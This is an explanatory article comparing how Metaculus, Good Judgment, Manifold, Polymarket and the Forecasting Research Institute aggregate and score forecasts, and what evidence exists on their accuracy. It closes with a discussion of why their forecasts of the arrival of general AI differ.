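# Metaculus compared with Good Judgment, Manifold, Polymarket and the Forecasting Research Institute

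## How does each of the five turn opinions into a probability?

People who argue about AI often quote forecasts from these five organisations, especially on when general AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Metaculus and Good Judgment run prediction polls, in which people earn scores for the probabilities they state and a formula combines their answers. Manifold and Polymarket run prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents on the dollar is read as a 30% probability. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses structured expert elicitation, surveying selected people under set rules and collecting their written reasons along with their probabilities.

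To compare all five, suppose that eleven people consider the same yes-or-no question. Ten of them think the probability of yes is 30%. The eleventh knows something the others don't and thinks it is 80%. The plain average is 34.5%, but most of the methods below would give a different number.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so that is the score to beat. Some publishers add the squared errors for both yes and no, which doubles every score, so 0.09 becomes 0.18 and the worst possible score rises from 1 to 2. Good Judgment's public site uses the doubled scale and Metaculus the single one, so a Brier score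 is hard to interpret without knowing its scale.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and falls without limit as that probability approaches 0. The two scores differ most at the extremes. A commenter under *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* complained that the Brier score hardly separates a wrong 97% from a wrong 99.999%. Those forecasts do get similar Brier scores, 0.94 and 1.00, but their log scores are −3.5 and −11.5. The difference matters a lot for questions about rare disasters, where the whole argument may be over whether a risk is 1% or 0.01%.

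Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting exactly what she believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a sensible-looking rule that is not proper, in which the score is simply the probability placed on the correct answer. If a forecaster is asked whether a fair die will land on six, her honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average under this rule, but a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. Under the log score, the honest answer scores higher, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the dishonest one.

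A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Two forecasters can be equally calibrated but differ in accuracy. Suppose half of a hundred events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 50% is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. A second forecaster gives 90% to fifty of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is better, at 0.09 compared with 0.25, because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

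Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, approvingly cites a study of about a million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and Kalshi (a rival real-money exchange). It found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, with some systematic errors in what the researchers call "highly consequential areas". This is good evidence that readers can take the probabilities, as a group, at face value. It can't be used to rank the four platforms, because one with mostly easy or vague forecasts could be as well calibrated as one with sharp forecasts.

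### Metaculus

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, where anyone can sign up and forecast. Staff write many of the questions; users propose others, which moderators select and edit. Newspapers quote the site's Community Prediction, which aggregates all users' forecasts on a question.

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's Community Prediction is a weighted median of each person's latest forecast. Metaculus orders these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the n-th a weight proportional to e^√n. Newer forecasts therefore count for more, but about √N of N forecasters have to change their minds before the published figure moves much. Past accuracy does not affect the weights. An older aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, did weight people by track record, but the site deprecated it in November 2024. Bots can also forecast, though the site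 leaves them out of its aggregates by default. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from 20 August 2026 in which a bot led the Summer Metaculus Cup.

Under this rule, the informed forecaster among the eleven people has the largest weight if she arrives last, but that is still only about 19% of the total, so the median stays at 30% even if she says 99%. Three newcomers at 80% would together hold 49.8% of the weight, just too little to change the median, while four would move it to 80%. One critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* found this hard to take seriously, because "you can't size your bets" and an expert counts the same as somebody guessing. But the same feature protects the forecast from cranks, because they can't give their opinions extra weight.

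On long-dated questions, the Community Prediction depends partly on which forecasters return. Metaculus now withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless its owner updates or reaffirms it. Users can change that setting, but the default on a year-long question is about five weeks. If the ten lose interest and she keeps reaffirming her forecast, theirs drop out and the Community Prediction goes to 80%, even though there is no new information and nobody has been persuaded.

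The informed forecaster can expect a reward for dissenting even though her forecast leaves the public probability unchanged. Metaculus awards points through two main scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 50% forecast scores 0, and an 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The Peer score is 100 times the average gap between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, and Peer scores sum to zero across all participants. If the event happens, the informed forecaster gets a Peer score of +98 and each of the other ten loses about 10. If it doesn't, she gets −125. Given her belief of 80%, she expects to gain about 53 points by dissenting.

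Both scores are averages over the time a question is open. If the question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. This stops forecasters from gaming questions that can only resolve "yes" early and "no" late, though it looks unfair to people who were right.

Metaculus is mostly reputation-based, as people often describe it, but some of its tournaments also offer cash prizes. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the top 1% on a leaderboard get a gold medal, the next 1% silver and the following 3% bronze. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus attributes most of its forecasters' motivation to the desire to be right, to learn and to contribute, and compares them to Wikipedia editors. Metaculus (2026) offered $5,000 in prizes for its Fall 2026 cup, and the blog Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which runs on the site, has a $10,000 pool. Under the current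 tournament rules, each forecaster's share is proportional to the square of her summed Peer scores, so doubling the score quadruples the prize.

Metaculus also pays a small group of Pro Forecasters to work on projects for clients. It picks them mainly from its own leaderboards and asks for at least 75 resolved questions, a year's experience and a history of writing clear comments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a team of ten Pros that Metaculus fielded against bots. The press tends to confuse the Pros' forecasts with the Community Prediction, and the Pros themselves with Good Judgment's superforecasters.

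Metaculus administrators decide outcomes using the published resolution criteria. They can resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts are unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. For unusually important questions, Metaculus may name a Resolution Council of one or more people to make the final decision.

### Good Judgment

Unlike Metaculus, which counts everyone's forecasts, Good Judgment selects its forecasters. The company grew out of the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project competed in a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. After each season, it took roughly the top 2% of its thousands of volunteers, called them superforecasters, and put them into teams of about a dozen who shared information and criticised each other's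 reasoning. The company still recruits a few people each year from Good Judgment Open, its free public site, based on their scores. The open site publishes its own crowd forecast, separate from the superforecasters' forecast.

Good Judgment pays its panel and sells the panel's forecasts to clients, including governments and firms. Its staff write the questions, often to meet a client's needs, and resolve them using sources named in advance.

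The project aggregated forecasts using three steps that the Community Prediction lacks or has only in part. It gave more weight to people with better records and to those who updated often, discounted old forecasts, and then, for large crowds, "extremised" the result by pushing it away from 50%. This last step corrects for the excess caution of people who each hold a different piece of the evidence. If ten people separately reach 70% on ten different grounds, all the evidence together probably justifies more than 70%. One common formula turns an average p into pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a > 1. Forecasts from teammates who have already pooled their evidence need less extremising.

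With the eleven people, the result now depends on the informed forecaster's record. If the formula gives her five times the weight of each of the others (a figure invented for illustration), the weighted average is 46.7%. If she is brilliant but new, she has no record, and the average falls back to 34.5%. Extremising that figure with a = 2 gives 22%, which is further from her view than anyone's original estimate. Extremising helps when the evidence is scattered across the group but does harm when one person holds most of it.

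Choosing who forecasts can matter more than how their forecasts are weighted. If the ten had never qualified for the panel, the published number would be hers. Do a few proven forecasters do better than a large crowd? *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* tests a version of this question on Metaculus's own forecasts. A commenter there pointed out that buyers are really choosing between a few good people at $200 an hour and a couple of hundred strangers who will forecast for almost nothing.

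### Manifold

Any Manifold user can create a market on almost anything, and other users bet on it in mana, a play currency that the site gives to newcomers and also sells. Manifold has no forecasting panel, forecast weights or question-writing staff. In 2024 it added a second currency that winners could redeem for cash, using a sweepstake legal model, but it returned to play money alone in 2025. Traders gain mana, a place on the leaderboards and the pleasure of being right in public.

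A small market may have no one to take the other side of a bet, so Manifold supplies an automated market maker, a pool of YES and NO shares that will always trade at a price set by a formula. In the simplest version, if the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, the probability is n / (y + n), and each trade must leave the product y × n unchanged. Suppose a market opens at 50% with 100 shares of each kind, and the ten bet it down to 30%. The pool now holds about 153 YES and 65 NO. To move the price to 80%, the informed trader must spend about 135 mana, for which she receives 237 YES shares, each worth one mana if the event happens. She values them at 190 mana, so she expects a profit, and her trade alone moves the published probability from 30% to 80%.

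The price is harder to move in a deeper pool. With ten times as many shares in the pool, the same move costs 1,345 mana, and a trader with 1,000 would get the price only to about 73%. In thin pools, people can also move prices without meaning to. A commenter on *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* attributed the narrow spikes in Manifold's price charts to inexperienced traders who did not understand how far a single bet would shift the price, and added that others quickly corrected them. A Manifold price settles when nobody is willing to spend more mana to move it, so the ten can correct our informed trader too, if they have mana left and still believe 30%.

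On Manifold, the person who made the market normally resolves it, and moderators step in when someone has plainly cheated or vanished. This lets people bet on questions that no official source will settle. In *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, a market with stakes in mana, the creator promised not to trade and said that, without a clear result, he would resolve the market to his own "subjective credence" that an AI system could have done it. Traders were therefore betting partly on his opinion. That can be quite reasonable among people who know and trust him, but the resulting 60% is less informative to people who don't.

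### Polymarket

Polymarket traders bet real money in the form of digital dollars, and each winning share pays $1. They post orders in an order book, a list of the prices at which people will buy and sell, rather than trading with an automated pool as on Manifold. The displayed probability is normally the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. When one trader will pay 35 cents for YES and another will pay 65 cents for NO, their combined dollar creates one new share of each.

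If the ten stand ready to sell YES at anything above 30 cents, the informed trader can buy from them until they run out of money or she does. Economists have shown that if every trader follows the Kelly rule, staking whatever fraction of their funds makes those funds grow fastest in the long run, the price settles at the average belief weighted by wealth. Suppose each of the ten has $1,000. If the informed trader also has $1,000, the price is 34.5%, the same as the unweighted average. With $10,000 it is 55%, and with $100,000 it is 75%. An uninformed trader with the same belief and the same money would move the price just as much, but one who keeps doing this gets poorer. Over many markets, that is the main reason to expect money to move towards people who know something.

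Polymarket settles most markets through UMA, a blockchain system in which people put up money behind a claim about what happened. According to Polymarket's documentation, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post an equal bond, and if nobody does, the market pays out. A first dispute leads to a new proposal, and a second leads to a day or two of debate and then a vote by holders of UMA's token, so a contested market takes four to six days. Short-term markets on whether a price will go up or down settle from an automatic price feed instead. Although the documentation describes proposing as open to anyone, OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, a security review of the code that links Polymarket's newer contracts to UMA, describes a managed version of the system in which administrators can restrict proposers to an approved list.

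The vote is a weakness because voting power depends on how many tokens a voter holds, and a voter may also have money in the market. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's demand for a "permanent" peace. In a case like that, traders are forecasting how token holders will interpret "permanent" rather than what will happen in Iran. The price is always the probability that the contract pays, which is usually, but not always, the probability that the event happens.

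### The Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has no platform that the public can join. It chooses and pays its forecasters, then publishes the median forecast of each group, usually with the spread and a summary of the reasons. Tetlock helped found FRI, and it draws on many of the superforecasters his earlier project identified, so its results are not wholly independent of Good Judgment's.

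FRI's best-known study is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Participants forecast in four stages. They first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they argued and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged these into mixed teams so that each group had to face the other's arguments. In the fourth, each mixed team read another team's written case and revised its forecasts once more. This design lets a reader see whether people still disagree after hearing each other's reasons.

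The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys participants at regular intervals, rather than holding one long debate like the XPT, to follow how opinion changes as AI does. FRI began it in 2025 with 339 experts and about 60 superforecasters. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people from policy work and think tanks. FRI chose this mix, and a different one would shift the headline median for "experts". Most LEAP participants answer on their own, without the team debates used in the XPT.

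Many of the questions that interest FRI, such as those about 2100, can't be scored in time to reward forecasters. For some of these, FRI uses intersubjective resolution, which scores a forecast against what a panel says or will say. In the XPT, participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the typical superforecaster and the typical expert would answer. FRI could check those predictions within months. LEAP has used a related method, asking what share of its own panel will later judge that a given scenario for AI progress came closest to the truth. The wording of that question has been disputed.

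The argument for the method is that when two groups think hard and can't confer, the truth is the most natural answer for both to give. This works only if each group can expect the other to find the truth. Suppose the informed forecaster earns a bonus for matching a panel of the other ten. She believes 80% but knows they will say 30%, so she has to answer 30% to earn the bonus. Asking separately for her own belief and her prediction of the other group's answer, as the XPT did, removes her reason to hide the 80%, but it also means she isn't rewarded for the accuracy of that number.

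If all eleven forecasters belong to one group, FRI would publish their median, which is 30%, as on Metaculus, and neither her money nor her record can change it. In a design like the XPT's, however, she can try to persuade the others. If she persuades five of the ten to raise their forecasts to 60%, the median becomes 60%. If she is the expert and the ten are superforecasters, FRI would report the two groups' figures side by side, 80% for the expert and 30% for the superforecasters.

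## Which source has been most accurate on the same questions?

Nobody has given all five organisations the same questions, so it isn't known which is most accurate overall. Good Judgment's superforecasters were more accurate than Polymarket in two recent comparisons, but Good Judgment ran both. The best experiments suggest that accuracy depends more on who is forecasting than on whether they answer a poll or trade in a market.

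### Polls against markets

The Good Judgment Project ran polls and markets on the same questions and randomly assigned most of its volunteers to one or the other. Its first markets used an order book, as Polymarket does, but with play money. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) summarises those early trials, which Atanasov and others published in 2017. Among ordinary volunteers, polls were more accurate than markets. The markets did worse than team polls when the answer was still months away, but the two were about equally accurate in the last few weeks.

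A shortage of traders may explain part of this. In its third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either order-book markets or markets with an automated market maker, which does the same job as Manifold's. The automated markets were more accurate across the 147 questions, and their advantage seemed largest soon after a question opened and on questions that attracted few traders. Polymarket's obscure markets may also have too few traders, though its biggest ones don't.

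By the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters to fill both a market and a set of poll teams, so Atanasov and colleagues could separate the effect of the people from the effect of the method. They scored four crowds on 136 questions. Each ordinary crowd had more than 400 people, while the superforecasters numbered 122 in the market and 139 in the polls. These are the average Brier scores, on the doubled scale:

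| | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters lowered the score by about 0.045, or 21%. Using polls rather than markets lowered it by only 0.015, which could easily be luck (p = 0.13). The formula for combining forecasts also mattered less than the people. A plain average of the superforecasters' poll answers scored 15% better than ordinary volunteers' answers combined with the project's full formula, which gave the best forecaster about 16 times the weight of a middling one.

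The comparison between the two superforecaster crowds is weaker evidence than the rest, because the project did not assign people to them at random. Of the 107 people who were already active superforecasters, 85 chose the polls, and most of the newly promoted ones stayed with the method they knew. A preference for polls among the keenest people could by itself explain the small gap. The 21% is not purely a measure of talent either, since superforecasters also had more practice and the project invited them to workshops. The source of their skill hardly matters, though, to somebody deciding whose forecasts to buy.

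Good Judgment's best-known statistic is that its forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than those of a prediction market for US intelligence analysts, on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, say the data don't show that superforecasters beat analysts who had access to secret information. The winning forecasts came from a weighted poll that mixed superforecasters with ordinary volunteers, and the analysts were trading in a market, so both the people and the method differed.

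### Platform against platform

Today's platforms write their own questions and open them at different times, so fair comparisons between them are rare. In 2023, a Metaculus employee compared Metaculus with Manifold on 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from one site to the other. Over the periods when both sites had forecasts, the average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus's Community Prediction and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus scored better on 48 of the 64 questions.

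That result probably isn't due to chance, but it's hard to generalise from. The bot's owner picked questions he liked, many of them about the war in Ukraine, and all of them had started on Metaculus, where they suited the users' interests. Metaculus had far more forecasters on these questions, while some of the Manifold markets probably had fewer than ten trades. Once the gap was public, any Manifold user could have made mana by copying Metaculus's forecasts, so the gap may not have lasted.

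Brier.fyi is a newer and larger comparison. It links markets about the same event on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and compares their scores. In *Calibration City*, the site's pseudonymous creator, wasabipesto, reported in 2025 on 931 linked markets. No platform won on every topic. Kalshi was ahead overall by a few per cent, Metaculus did best on science, and both Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport. Manifold ranked low. The matching is looser than in the 64-question comparison because linked markets can differ in their wording and trading dates.

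Good Judgment's forecasts are mostly behind a paywall, so the comparisons with Polymarket come from Good Judgment itself. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared the probabilities that both sources gave for a raise, hold or cut at 25 interest-rate meetings of four central banks. When he averaged the scores by meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126. Across all 1,756 daily forecasts, the scores were 0.135 and 0.159, and the superforecasters were ahead on 76% of days.

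The number of daily forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Each meeting had about 70, but whoever is closer to the truth on Monday will usually still be closer on Tuesday. The 25 meetings are not fully independent either, since central banks often respond to the same inflation. A few surprising decisions could account for much of the gap, and Karvetski gives no margin of error.

Good Judgment's other comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), covers 16 US Senate races and uses forecasts from the day before the election. Alaska was too close to call when the scores were published, so the company gave two sets. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 if Mary Peltola won Alaska, or 0.108 and 0.130 if Dan Sullivan won.

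Either way the superforecasters were ahead, but sixteen races on one night are much less informative than sixteen unrelated events. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won all five. Opinion polls tend to err in the same direction across states, so leaning slightly further towards the Democrats could have produced several of these successes at once. Iowa contributed most to the gap, with superforecasters giving the winner 52% and Polymarket giving him 43%. If Peltola won, Iowa alone accounts for more than a third of the total.

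Superforecasters can also look up Polymarket's price before they answer, while most traders can't see forecasts that Good Judgment sells. This advantage isn't visible in Good Judgment's scores. A client might not care, because the panel's forecast is still the better one to have, but the panel might do worse without the market.

### Calibration across a million forecasts

The study Tabarrok cites for the accuracy of prediction markets is much larger than any of these comparisons. Michael Gilead's group at Tel Aviv University examined 1,014,122 forecasts from the same four platforms as Brier.fyi, spanning ten years and twelve subjects. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate after that mainly because participants got better at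 telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The group also found that forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. A reader could correct for this by lowering technology forecasts slightly, but the correction would be crude for AI, because the bias is an average over all sorts of technology questions and the forecasters in FRI's XPT underestimated AI progress.

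*The knowability of the future*, a preprint of the study, reported that calibration held across platforms. Small differences in calibration between platforms can still be misleading. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, gives an average calibration error of 1.6 percentage points for Kalshi and 2.0 for Polymarket, measured halfway through each market's life. But 88% of the Kalshi markets had prices between 45% and 50% at that point, mostly because Kalshi lists huge numbers of short-term contracts that are close to coin flips. Excluding markets in that price range lowers Kalshi's error to 0.7 points and raises Polymarket's to 2.6. The measured difference between the exchanges therefore depends heavily on what people were betting on.

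Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, makes the more basic objection that calibration is the wrong measure, since a market could achieve it in a sport without draws by giving every team 50%. The Good Judgment Project's data support this. Atanasov and colleagues broke down the scores from the fourth season and found that the superforecasters were no better calibrated than the ordinary volunteers. In the polls, the two groups' calibration errors were almost identical, at 0.009 and 0.008, and in the markets the superforecasters' error was larger. Their advantage, and the reason for selecting them, was that they gave higher probabilities to the events that happened and lower ones to those that didn't. Comparing the four crowds on calibration alone would have missed this.

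Decker prefers to compare the Brier scores of market prices with those of other forecasts of the same events. He found that the markets consistently beat every other forecast he tested except sports-betting odds, which also come from markets. On questions about conflict, they beat ViEWS, a statistical system that forecasts combat deaths. But Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets did worse than simple rules at forecasting infectious disease, a subject in which few traders have any training.

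### Does real money help?

In an experiment Servan-Schreiber ran more than 20 years ago, a play-money market and a real-money market were about equally accurate on American football games. He cites this result in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026) to reject the claim, often made by supporters of Polymarket and Kalshi, that those markets' prices are accurate because traders have something to lose.

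His newer evidence comes from Hypermind, a play-money market he helped to found, so he has a stake in the answer. Hypermind's Brier score was 0.119 over 1,141 markets, compared with 0.165 for 259 Polymarket markets and 0.199 for 183 Kalshi markets. Much of the difference between the two real-money exchanges comes from their choice of topics. If both had Hypermind's mix of politics, economics and other subjects, Kalshi would score 0.151, slightly better than Polymarket's 0.155.

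Hypermind's lead over them may not mean much either. To get a comparable score, Servan-Schreiber split each market with several possible outcomes into separate yes-or-no questions, and it can be easy to score well on these. Someone who knows nothing about a race with ten candidates can give each 10% and score 0.09. The questions and years also differ, and he concludes only that the three are in the same range.

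That still counts against the view that accuracy requires real money, but it doesn't show that any play-money market will do as well. Hypermind gives everybody the same starting sum and never tops it up, so poor forecasters lose influence and good ones gain it. It also pays its best traders a few thousand euros a year in prizes. Manifold sells mana, so poor forecasters there can buy back the influence they have lost.

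Decker tested whether more money makes a real-money market more accurate. He studied the money that Polymarket traders reinvest after lucky wins, because popular markets attract more money but may also be easier or harder to forecast, which would distort a simple comparison of large and small markets. Traders put much of their winnings into other markets of the kinds they already trade in. A surprising election result can therefore send extra money into markets on basketball or New York's weather for reasons unrelated to either. Decker found that this money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. He doesn't rule out a slower effect, in which people invest in better forecasting because they expect a large market.

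That slower effect fits with research by Theis Ingerslev Jensen of Yale and co-authors at London Business School on two years of Polymarket trading by 1.72 million accounts. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) summarises their finding that about 3% of accounts belonged to skilled traders, who supplied the market's accuracy. Together with market makers, who earn money by offering to buy and sell, these traders took more than 30% of all gains. Most of the other traders added no accuracy, but their losses gave the skilled ones an incentive to trade.

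Money probably helps Polymarket, mainly by attracting and rewarding a small group of good forecasters. The Good Judgment Project found such a group by scoring its volunteers. Trading profits identified good forecasters about as well as poll scores did. People who became superforecasters by making play money in the project's markets later did as well in its polls as those who had qualified through polls.

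### Forecasts made years ahead

Almost all of this evidence concerns events weeks or months away. The XPT is a better guide to longer forecasts, though it compared groups of people rather than platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

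Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which such rules predict well. Participants also overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

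The superforecasters may have lost their lead simply because they were up against experts rather than ordinary volunteers. Another possible reason is that part of their skill lies in following the news. Half of the Good Judgment Project's questions lasted 82 days or less, and its forecasters could update as often as they liked. The XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022 and could not revise them as events unfolded. Forecasts about AI in the 2030s or 2100 are much more like the XPT's questions, so superforecasters' success on questions about central banks and elections is limited evidence that they will be right about AI.

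### AI forecasters

AI systems now do about as well as skilled people on some of these tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced the result on FRI's own benchmark. Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts used in the comparison date from 2024. The AI systems also get considerable help from human forecasters. *The copier line* explains that half of the benchmark's questions come from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and a fourth platform, INFER, and that the AI systems see the human forecast from ten days before their own is due. Metaculus compares the two more directly by having its Pro Forecasters and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson reports that the Pros' lead over the bots fell from 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, when a team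 of ten Pros effectively tied with the ten best bots (p = 0.935). That summer, the Pros still led a team of all 274 bots by 12 points, and four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

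## Why do they give different dates for general AI?

Metaculus's forecasters expect general AI in about 2030, while the experts on FRI's LEAP panel expect it in about 2050. Much of the gap arises because the two groups define general AI differently and so are forecasting different events. Who answers also matters. In 2022, superforecasters and Metaculus users forecast nearly the same event, and their dates were still 20 years apart.

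### The latest figures

Metaculus's main question is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the "first general AI system". It listed a median of 8 November 2030 in both July and October 2026. A forecast with 1,900 participants rarely stays the same to the day for three months, so the October figure may be out of date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's figures from a survey in April and May. Reynolds says in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that some of LEAP's superforecasters qualified through Good Judgment. The superforecasters' answer is therefore a rough guide to what Good Judgment's panel might say.

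*AGI When?* is Manifold's main market on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Polymarket's rival Kalshi has real-money contracts on whether any company will announce AGI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* listed them in June 2026.

| Source | Date | Forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July to October 2026 | Median November 2030, middle half March 2028 to October 2036 | One system passes tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics |
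| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 | Most LEAP panellists agree that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2047 | Same as for the experts |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Expected year 2046 | An AI can pass a high-quality Turing test |
| Kalshi | June 2026 | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | A company announces that it has achieved AGI |

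LEAP's medians leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If it does arrive, the experts see a 75% chance of it arriving by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, their median is roughly 2057. Metaculus's median already allows for the possibility that general AI never arrives, so the like-for-like gap between the Metaculus and LEAP medians is closer to 27 years than 20.

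### What counts as general AI

To count as general AI on Metaculus, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to identify it as a machine. It must also answer questions from many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and have robotic skills such as assembling a model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and also too loose, because it doesn't test whether a system can complete long projects or produce new scientific ideas. A system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

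Metaculus's figures seem to put superintelligence before general AI, and the robotics test may explain why. Its forecasters expect a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass an easier set of tests, in September 2027, and the first superintelligence 28 months later. That would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians can't strictly be added like this, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. But some forecasters may well expect a superintelligence to exist before a robot can build the car.

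LEAP's standard requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It does not require robots. Running the system can cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The definition of general AI can make a large difference to forecasts, because people who expect an AI to pass a set of tests don't necessarily expect it to be able to do everyone's job. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for a system that could pass a list of tests much like Metaculus's. Hadshar, writing with FRI, compares this with a survey that participants answered soon afterwards. In that survey, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap and full substitute for human labour, or equally transformative. More superforecasters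 answered the survey, and FRI didn't reward accuracy in it, but those differences probably don't explain so large a drop.

### When the panel is the judge

LEAP's AGI question depends on what most panellists will agree has happened, rather than directly on what AI can do. An earlier LEAP question relied even more heavily on the panel's judgement, and the result misled people. In 2025, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. Experts predicted that, on average, 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, and FRI reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

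But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. FRI scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, which comes to 35%. If another panellist expected the same shares but had a best answer of 23%, she would think rapid progress only about 5% likely. In practice, panellists' probabilities can't be worked out from their answers, because many of them probably misread the question, as one superforecaster admitted he had.

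FRI corrected its report, and *Introducing LEAP* now describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger of FRI defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas FRI can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. He also pointed out that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the whole report, but wanted FRI to ask panellists for their own probabilities as well.

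Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also made an objection that the correction doesn't address. The slow scenario was already ambitious, with household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus's forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no lower option to choose, and the label "slow" may have raised everyone's idea of normal progress.

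The 2026 AGI question is better because it asks for a probability. But a panellist who thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit that AGI exists should still give a later date than the one when she expects AGI to arrive.

### Who answers

The XPT allows the closest comparison of different groups' forecasts under one definition of general AI. When it closed on 31 October 2022, the superforecasters' median date was 2060, the experts' 2046 and Metaculus's 2040. According to 80,000 Hours, the superforecasters gave only a 25% chance of general AI by 2048, eight years after Metaculus's median.

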